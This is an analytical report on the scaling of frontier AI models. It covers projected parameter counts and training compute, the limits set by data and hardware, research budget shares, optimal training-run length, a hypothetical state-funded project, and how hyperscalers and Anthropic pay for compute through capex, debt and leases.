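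Frontier models then became smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The main reason was probably the cost of serving users. Processing a token for a user takes a third as much compute as training on it, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, serving has used as much compute as training.

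Shrinking a model reduces its quality surprisingly little. Under Besiroglu's version of the formula, a developer who halves the best parameter count and doubles the text raises the reducible loss by only 3%, and halves the arithmetic for every token served. At a quarter of the best size, the reducible loss rises by 12%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget.

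Limited server memory also favored smaller models. Nesov estimates that the largest training runs behind the models of 2024 could have supported 4.2 trillion total parameters, while two linked H100 servers could run a model with only 1.3 trillion at a reasonable speed. Lockwood (*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, 2026) thinks developers sized mainstream models to fit on a single H100 server. An unusually large OpenAI model cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o at its launch. Better data and methods also helped small models catch up. Scientific American reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion did so.

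Model sizes have risen again since larger memory systems arrived. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026). A representative of Moonshot, its Chinese developer, said more parameters can raise the upper limit of a model's capability.

The largest claims come from Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters were in training, but not which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 had not appeared by early December.

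| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | Disclosed |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1–1.8 trillion | Press report and rumour |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | Outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 400 billion | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed |
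| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Stated by Musk |
| Grok V9-Medium | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Stated by xAI |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 10 trillion | Nesov's guess |
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 6 or 10 trillion | Stated by Musk |

Even one company's stated model sizes do not rise steadily. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) describes Grok V9-Medium as about three times the size of the model then in production. That would put the production model at about 500 billion parameters, far fewer than Grok 4. Counting only disclosed figures, the largest models grew 16-fold from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, or about 1.6-fold a year.

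### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov expects parameter counts to rise far faster in the next few years:

| Year | Power for the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

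Nesov assumes that each training run lasts three months at 40% utilisation, and that each developer has 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and 40 by the end of 2030. For dense models, Nesov uses 40 tokens per parameter, a figure from Meta's Llama 3 experiments. For sparse models, this rises to 120 tokens per active parameter when the model has 8 times as many total parameters as active ones, and to 240 when it has 30 times as many. Nesov assumes the first ratio for 2026 and the second from 2028, when Kyber racks could hold such models.

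The projection also assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of unique training data are available. The 2028 run would ideally use 900 trillion, 4.5 times as many. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly, so the developer repeats the data 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be.

Serving such a model might be affordable, because the cost of processing a user's input depends on active parameters, which grow only sixfold by 2028, and newer chips do the arithmetic more cheaply. Nesov suggests a price of $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Claude Mythos 5, and thinks it could be lower.

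Very little of the projected growth comes directly from a larger budget. Compute rises 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, and the square-root rule turns that into 3.9 times the parameters, or about 40 trillion. The other 200 trillion come from the higher ratio and the shortage of data. Repeating Nesov's calculation without one or both of them gives much smaller models:

| Assumptions | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
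| Ratio of 30, 200 trillion unique tokens (Nesov) | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Ratio of 30, enough data | 110 trillion | 370 trillion |
| Ratio of 8, 200 trillion unique tokens | 75 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Ratio of 8, enough data | 42 trillion | 140 trillion |

The weakest assumption is that developers will combine a high ratio with repeated data. Nesov bases the even split on a paper that, by Nesov's own account, only "vaguely" suggests it, and Abnar's experiments do not test repeated data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, meaning they learn its particular details instead of patterns that apply to new text. The largest models it tested had only 8.5 billion total parameters, so the effect could differ at the frontier. Still, the finding gives developers a reason to keep the ratio lower when text is scarce,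 and Nesov accepts that high ratios help less in that case.

The hardware may also be late. A commenter on Nesov's post relays a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber racks will be delayed. Without them or something similar from another maker, developers would have to use the previous generation, whose memory Nesov estimates would limit models to 83 trillion parameters. That is enough for the 75-trillion model in the table but not for one of 240 trillion. Another commenter prefers a newer scaling formula, Farseer, in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. That would mean fewer parameters and an even greater need for text. Nesov replies correctly that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but most of the evidence for the square-root rule has the same limitation.

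The largest models of 2028 seem more likely to have between 40 and 110 trillion total parameters, if the compute arrives on time. Even the full jump to 240 trillion would bring a modest gain under the loss formula. Nesov guesses that the 2028 model would have 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 one, which would lower the reducible loss by about 40%.

### When text runs short

Scarce data makes Nesov's models larger, but it also reduces the benefit of the extra parameters. Suppose a developer has reached the best split of compute between parameters and data but can find no more text, so all further compute must go into parameters. With Besiroglu's values, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 28%, close to the usual 34%. The second lowers it by 18% and the third by 10%. About half of the original reducible loss would remain however large the model became.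 Repeating the text would help, at least for the first few passes.

How soon this matters depends on what counts as usable data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words of unique text. After allowing for quality, repetition, images and video, it estimates the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion training tokens by 2030. Nesov's 200 trillion unique tokens, repeated almost four times, come to nearly 800 trillion, close to the bottom of that range. With an amount in the upper part of the range, even the 2031 run would have enough data, and its model would be about a quarter of the projected size.

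Developers can partly relieve a shortage of training data by buying private data or using compute to generate synthetic text, and Musk plans to train Grok 5 on everything SpaceX has recorded in 25 years. This spending doesn't add parameters by itself, but it makes a larger model more worthwhile.

### Spending that adds no parameters

Developers can also use compute to improve a model without making it larger, by training it longer on tasks or letting it generate more tokens for each answer. An answer with ten times as many tokens takes roughly as much compute as one from a model with ten times the active parameters. Developers can reserve long answers for hard questions, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every question.

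Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to keep models small. The model must generate many attempts during training, so one that is too large for a tightly linked group of chips is slow to train as well as to use. GPT-5's smaller training run fits this pattern.

Longer answers can also make up for having few active parameters. In Abnar's experiments, models with high ratios did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, perhaps because they did less arithmetic per token. When the models wrote out intermediate steps, those with high ratios gained more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

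It is not yet clear whether these methods can replace larger models. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov points to signs that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks mostly draws out abilities that a model already has from its training on text. If so, developers will eventually need larger models to keep improving, and reinforcement learning only delays the expense. If reinforcement learning instead creates new abilities, developers could keep raising their training budgets for years with little growth in parameters.

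## How large could a single run become if its funder chose to spend far more?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done a training run almost ten times the size of Grok 4's by using all its chips for three months, which would have taken ChatGPT offline. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip), with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. At 35% utilisation, that is enough for nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users, so its research chips alone could have done about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time.

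Those chips were spread across many places, but single sites are also far larger than known runs require. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Over three months, that is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Grok 4's training compute. Colossus 2 could now do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

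### The slack in research budgets

Denain and Wu found that final runs took only a modest share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took a year's research compute spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from what is known about the released models. Companies pay for a model's research months before its release, so Denain and Wu shifted the release dates by one quarter to match the spending. They didn't know the exact chip prices or utilisation, so they drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges.

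The results are rough. The share of MiniMax's research compute that went to final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. At the top of that range, the share would be nearly half. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but the 12.2% figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

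OpenAI's share depends on how its reported depreciation is interpreted. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the $5 billion total for 2024 combines $3 billion for training models with $2 billion for research chips, an estimate based on $1 billion of reported depreciation. Other interpretations of that $1 billion give a total of $4 billion to $7 billion and a share of 7% to 12%.

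The last column below shows how much larger final runs would have been if each company had put half its research compute into one run.

| Company | Research compute in one year | Share used by final runs | Increase if one run took half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 5.2-fold |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.2-fold |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 4.1-fold |

The comparison is with all of a year's final runs combined, so the increase over the largest single run would be greater. Half of OpenAI's research compute cost $2.5 billion, about twelve times the $200 million that Epoch AI uses as a rough cost for GPT-4.5.

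With a constant number of chips, however, a run that used half of a year's research compute would need every research chip for six months. A three-month run on half of the chips would get only an eighth of the year's compute, or 1.3 times what OpenAI's final runs of 2024 used in total. Fast growth helps somewhat, because if a lab's capacity quadruples over a year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, the last three months provide about two-fifths of that year's compute.

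Anthropic may have already used up much of its room to spend more on a single run. It spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Outside guesses for Claude Mythos imply a cost of $500 million to $2.1 billion, between an eighth and a half of the 2025 total, although part of the run may have taken place in 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers. If research took just over half of the bill, then half of the research spending would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, barely more than the highest guess for Mythos.

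### What a lab would give up

If OpenAI had raised final runs from 9.6% to 50% of its spending on research compute, it would have had to cut the rest of that spending by 45%. The rest pays for synthetic data and for experiments that show which methods work before a developer risks a large run on them. The loss in computation would be smaller than the loss in dollars, since chips used for experiments spend more time idle while researchers fix bugs and restart failed jobs.

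Experiments also make later runs more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, with an interval of two to six. At that rate, a 5.2-fold larger run provides the same gain as about 18 months of better methods, so a lab whose methods stopped improving would lose its advantage in that time. Cutting experiments by 45% would presumably slow progress without stopping it, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

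A lab behind the frontier might be able to skip more of this work by copying what others have found. In Denain and Wu's data, MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses this to argue that copying cannot replace experiments.

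A lab could also reassign the chips it uses to serve customers. If OpenAI had moved all of that capacity to research in 2025, its research compute would have roughly doubled. But this would have ended the sales that help pay for the chips, so a lab could do it only briefly or with a funder willing to replace the lost revenue.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5

OpenAI could easily have paid for a larger training run for GPT-5 than it did. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and repeating GPT-4.5's training would have cost about 2% of the 2025 figure.

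Epoch AI's explanation is that developers could gain more per dollar from post-training than from pre-training, the initial training on text. Until late 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The actual saving varies from one test to another.

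OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But developers have to test such methods on the model itself, and each test takes longer and costs more on a large model. They also need practice tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

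Outsiders inferred this account, but it fits the spending figures. The research budget nearly doubled while the final run shrank. Another billion dollars for OpenAI in early 2025 would probably have paid for more experiments and post-training.

### Training for longer

A lab can also enlarge a run by running the same chips for longer. Based on 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

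Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when extra time stops helping. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date T and starts training at date S, with the chips and methods available then. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute from a fixed budget is proportional to

> e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting earlier gives a longer run but commits the lab to worse chips and methods. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length:

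> T − S = 1/g

When the researchers counted only the improvement in chips, at g = 0.28 a year, the best length was 3.6 years. Better methods shorten it considerably. In its later update, Epoch AI assumed that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold. Then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The same formula shows how much a lab loses by choosing another length:

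| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A one-year run gets nearly as much from a given budget as a run of the best length, but a two-year run gets less than half as much. Lengthening today's runs from three months to 8.6 gives 2.9 times as many operations on the same chips. But to meet the same deadline, the lab must start 5.6 months earlier with worse chips and methods, which reduces the advantage to 1.5-fold.

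The model assumes that labs buy their chips. A lab that rents a small part of the available capacity does better to wait and then use many chips for a short time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but a lab that rents whole data centres for years is in much the same position as an owner. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, and including them in the model shortens the best run length to 6.5 months at the 2022 rates. If the lab can add new chips during the run, the best length rises to 10.2 months.

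Epoch AI expects training time to reach its limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, suggested a later date. Runs would reach nine months only at the end of the decade if they started at 90 days, as with Llama 3, and grew 30% a year. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers expanded their clusters faster.

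### The overhang that nobody used

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3, Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that companies could already pay for far larger runs. An overhang is a period in which people could build a much more powerful system but have not yet realised they can. Jones put the cost of GPT-3's training compute at $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Given these budgets, Jones thought it entirely plausible that a company would fund a $1 billion run a hundred times larger than GPT-3, and expected projects of that size within months.

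Jones also considered obstacles other than money. OpenAI's researchers expected their scaling law to break down at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Connecting 500,000 chips would be much harder than connecting 500. Jones estimated that GPT-3's chips were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several runs a hundred times larger could have exhausted the supply if they happened at once.

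No such jump followed. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 68 times as much. The first model known to have used more than 100 times GPT-3's compute was Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, more than three years after the post. Growth over that period was close to the long-run trend.

Jones was right that money was available. The amortised cost of GPT-4's run was only $40 million, and even its whole cluster cost less than $1 billion. The scaling law also did not break down at the amount of compute OpenAI's researchers had expected, as Grok 4 later used almost 600 times that amount. But Jones misjudged how many people would react to GPT-3 in the same way. Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that persuading those who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than expected.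 The writer Gwern had similarly argued in the comments that Google's AI labs did not believe larger models would keep improving. Chip supply might still have delayed a rush of huge runs, but nobody tried one, so the episode doesn't show how serious that limit was.

The gap between budgets and training costs has since narrowed. On Jones's figures, the three companies' combined budgets were at least 20,000 times the cost of GPT-3, while the whole industry's AI capex is now about 2,000 times the cost of Grok 4. The two totals cover different things, so the comparison is rough. But a run with 100 times Grok 4's compute would cost about $50 billion at the same price per operation, too much for any company to treat as a minor research expense.

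### A state-funded project

A government could pay for a run beyond any one company's means and make companies pool their chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, considered a US project that would spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Their calculation for the Apollo share is

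> 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The sum in brackets covers three years of purchases, with chips improving 1.3-fold a year. The run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles its speed.

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to US companies and assumed the project would take over most of those chips. This gave them 27 million H100-equivalents, 18 times the capacity of Colossus 2, and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic of the first calculation, the same chips would produce 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 therefore fairly summarises both calculations. It is 400 times Grok 4's compute and about 10,000 times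 GPT-4's.

Berg and Ho describe this as about two years ahead of schedule, but the lead depends on how fast the largest runs grow. If they grow fourfold a year from Grok 4, they reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, 22 months after the project would. With fivefold growth, they reach it 15 months after the project. Berg and Ho also say that pooling existing chips, without extra money, would bring progress forward by about a year.

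The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think planned gas plants and emergency government powers could supply it, which would leave chips as the tighter limit.

The estimate assumes that such large orders would not push up chip prices. It also leaves out the time for intermediate runs, which developers use to find problems before they scale up. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff effort than expected, and this project would attempt a far larger step. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start such a project, could also cut off its supply of chips.

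The estimate assumed about three years of purchases, so a government that started now would miss the 2027 date. Private spending has already exceeded the assumed budget. Global AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, four times the Apollo share, yet OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. A state project today would therefore contribute most by pooling existing chips.

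### The growth rate after a jump

The table shows how much training compute grows each year if the trend is fivefold, a funder uses one of these options in year 2, and budgets then resume their usual growth from the higher level. The row for the state project uses the project's 7.4-fold lead over the fivefold trend at the end of 2027.

| Option | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Lead over the trend |
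|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 5× | 5× | 5× | 5× | None |
| Half of research compute in one run (OpenAI, 2024) | 5× | 26× | 5× | 5× | 12 months |
| 8.6 months of training instead of 3 | 5× | 14× | 5× | 5× | 8 months, less 5.6 months of extra training |
| Jones's hundredfold jump | 5× | 500× | 5× | 5× | 34 months |
| State project | 5× | 37× | 5× | 5× | 15 months |
| Sustained acceleration | 5× | 7.5× | 7.5× | 7.5× | 3 months more each year |

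Only sustained acceleration changes the growth rate after year 2. A lab that has put half its research compute into one run can at most double that share, and a run that already lasts nine months gains little from lasting longer. Raising the share and extending the run also overlap, because a longer run is one way to use more of the research budget.

A lab can gradually raise the share of its computing power that goes to its final training run over several years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year even if labs' total computing power grew more slowly. If the total grew threefold a year, final runs could keep growing fivefold a year for about three years, as their share of the total rose from a tenth to a half. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

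A state project's lead would be expensive to keep. If the project's budget stayed at 0.8% of GDP after the first run, its runs would grow only slightly faster than chips improve. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, runs following the trend of fivefold annual growth would catch up in about 20 months.

Jones described one way a jump could lead to lasting acceleration. If a run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's produced a model clearly better than people at a wide range of work, investors would pay for larger runs until the biggest models cost a substantial fraction of world output. Grok 4 passed that size in July 2025, for about half the $1 billion Jones had assumed. For growth to speed up in this way, the results of each run would have to lead investors to increase the next budget by a larger multiple than the last.

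## Where does the money come from?

Until about 2024, the largest technology companies paid for almost all their data centres with cash from their own businesses. They now borrow as well, and so do companies that exist only to buy chips and lease them out. The frontier labs own very little hardware and rent it from these companies on contracts that last for years. Lenders put up the money for the chips because they expect the contracts to bring in a steady income.

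Renting a data centre greatly reduces the money a lab needs upfront, because a year's use costs less than a quarter of what it costs to build and equip one. For example, Anthropic committed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and its monthly payments to SpaceX run through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### How much the builders spend

Published capex totals differ mainly because they include different companies. FactSet (2026), a financial data firm, covers the five hyperscalers. TrendForce, a market research firm whose forecast appears in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, adds four Chinese companies.

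| Companies counted | Period and measure | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Financial year 2026, cash only | Over $690 billion |
| The same five | Calendar 2026, with finance leases and customer prepayments | Close to $800 billion |
| The same five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | 2026 | $957 billion |
| The same nine | 2027 | Over $1.5 trillion |

A finance lease is a long rental that companies account for much like a purchase, although they pay little cash when they sign. TrendForce's figures imply growth of 106% in 2026 and about 60% in 2027. S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, counts SpaceX with the five American companies. Gibson (2026) reports on S&P's research in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* but does not define the $1.3 trillion in the title. That figure would be a plausible total for those six companies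 in 2027.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capex. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). TrendForce had earlier expected growth of 50% in 2027. Estimates FactSet collected in July put the five companies' cash capex at just over $900 billion in financial year 2028, which would mean a sharp slowdown after 2026. The upward revisions make TrendForce's higher forecast more plausible, though some of the extra money covers higher memory prices.

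Even when capex doubles in a year, it grows much more slowly than training costs, which rise 3.5-fold a year. So for training costs to keep growing at that rate, training must take a rising share of the industry's spending.

### Capex overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it spends on investment. Epoch AI compared it with cash capex at the five hyperscalers, using their quarterly accounts from April 2023 to March 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

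If these trends continue, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow grows 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38). A year after the two are equal, operating cash flow would cover 72% of capex, and a year later 52%. The companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares to cover the rest.

The date of the crossing is less certain than the trend toward it. The crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 depending on where the cash-flow trend starts, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about one quarter. Epoch AI's trends also give very different dates for different companies: before mid-2026 for Oracle, around mid-2026 for Amazon, early 2027 for Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and the third quarter of 2028 for Microsoft.

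Epoch AI's data end in March 2026, so the crossing is an extrapolation. Individual companies' accounts fit it well. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though operating cash flow rose 30%. Oracle's capex reached 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47% four years earlier.

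Microsoft's operating cash flow appears to cover its capex comfortably, partly because Epoch AI counts only capex paid in cash. Including finance leases, Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on capex in its fiscal second quarter, compared with $35.8 billion of operating cash flow. The treatment of leases may also help explain why S&P is more pessimistic than Epoch AI. S&P expects negative free cash flow at all six companies in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, and generally assumes that capex growth will slow from 2028. FactSet's July estimates still showed positive free cash flow at Alphabet and Microsoft in 2026.

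According to a Reuters analysis cited by The Next Web, the five companies' yearly capex will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow will rise by $340 billion. That would be $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

### Borrowing, new shares and leases

A profitable company can borrow to keep investing when its capex exceeds its cash flow. All five hyperscalers still report profits, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its useful life. Their new borrowing rose from 9% of capex in financial year 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their capex was about $490 billion over roughly the same period, which implies about $157 billion of new debt in a year. Their total debt reached about $700 billion.

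The companies started borrowing before their capital spending exceeded their cash flow, partly because they also use cash for dividends and share buybacks. Cutting those would free more money for chips but lower their share prices somewhat.

Alphabet has also sold new shares. Its $84.75 billion offering in June 2026 was the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. About $45 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as capital spending on AI. The other $40 billion mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, which leaves Alphabet with more cash to invest.

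Leases are harder to see in the accounts. A hyperscaler can commit to renting a data centre for many years instead of building one, and the owner borrows against that commitment. FactSet puts such commitments at about $820 billion across the five companies, none of it yet on their balance sheets as debt. Oracle's commitments are the largest relative to its size, with leases of 15 to 19 years that total almost three times its planned capex for financial year 2027.

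Most of the five companies could borrow much more. At all but Oracle, total debt is no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July 2026 S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Investors still offered Amazon 2.5 times the $25 billion it wanted from its latest bond issue, down from 3.2 times for its March issue.

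### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic cannot borrow as cheaply as Alphabet, because it has a much shorter record of steady income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it nevertheless got the use of $34.5 billion of Google's TPU systems, with a total power of more than one gigawatt:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company called AI XPV Platform borrowed against that lease. It is a special purpose vehicle, meaning that it exists only for this kind of transaction and holds the chips, the lease and the debt together. Funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, led the lending, with Blackstone, another investment firm, and several banks.
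3. The vehicle buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google make TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then makes up what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

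The debt has three parts, or tranches, which carry different risks:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Treasury yield + 1 percentage point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Lenders in tranche B rely on Anthropic's payments and on the resale value of used chips. They charge 2.75 percentage points more than lenders in A2. As Epoch AI points out, A2's guarantee explains only part of this difference, because A2's lenders also have the earlier claim on the money. At tranche B's rate, A2 would cost $660 million more in interest each year once fully drawn.

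Interest is nonetheless a modest part of what Anthropic pays. If it repaid the whole $34.5 billion in five equal yearly instalments, each would be about $8.2 billion at 6% interest, roughly the average rate across the tranches. At 10%, each would be $9.1 billion, only 11% more. Because the lease is so short, most of every payment goes towards the chips. The guarantee therefore affects how many lenders will take part more than it affects the price of computing.

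The buildings have separate loans with a similar structure. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the data-centre company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf gave Google rights to buy its shares in return. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest there, which Epoch AI attributes to possible construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

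### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's filings for its share offering give an unusually detailed account of a lab's obligations. In the amended filing of 10 November 2026, its purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) sets out. The filing gives the amounts due in the first year and by the end of 2030, from which the rest follows by subtraction:

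| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies. Google is due the most, $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon with $110 billion and Microsoft with $44.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the clouds deliver it. The commitments are still growing quickly. Google's was $114.5 billion in the first public filing on 26 October and rose by almost $7 billion within a week (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

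Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $8.9 billion it spent in the whole first half. The third-quarter figure comes from 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news item on the filing. It also reports that compute rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. About half of the third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, went to short-term contracts, which Anthropic describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year ones.

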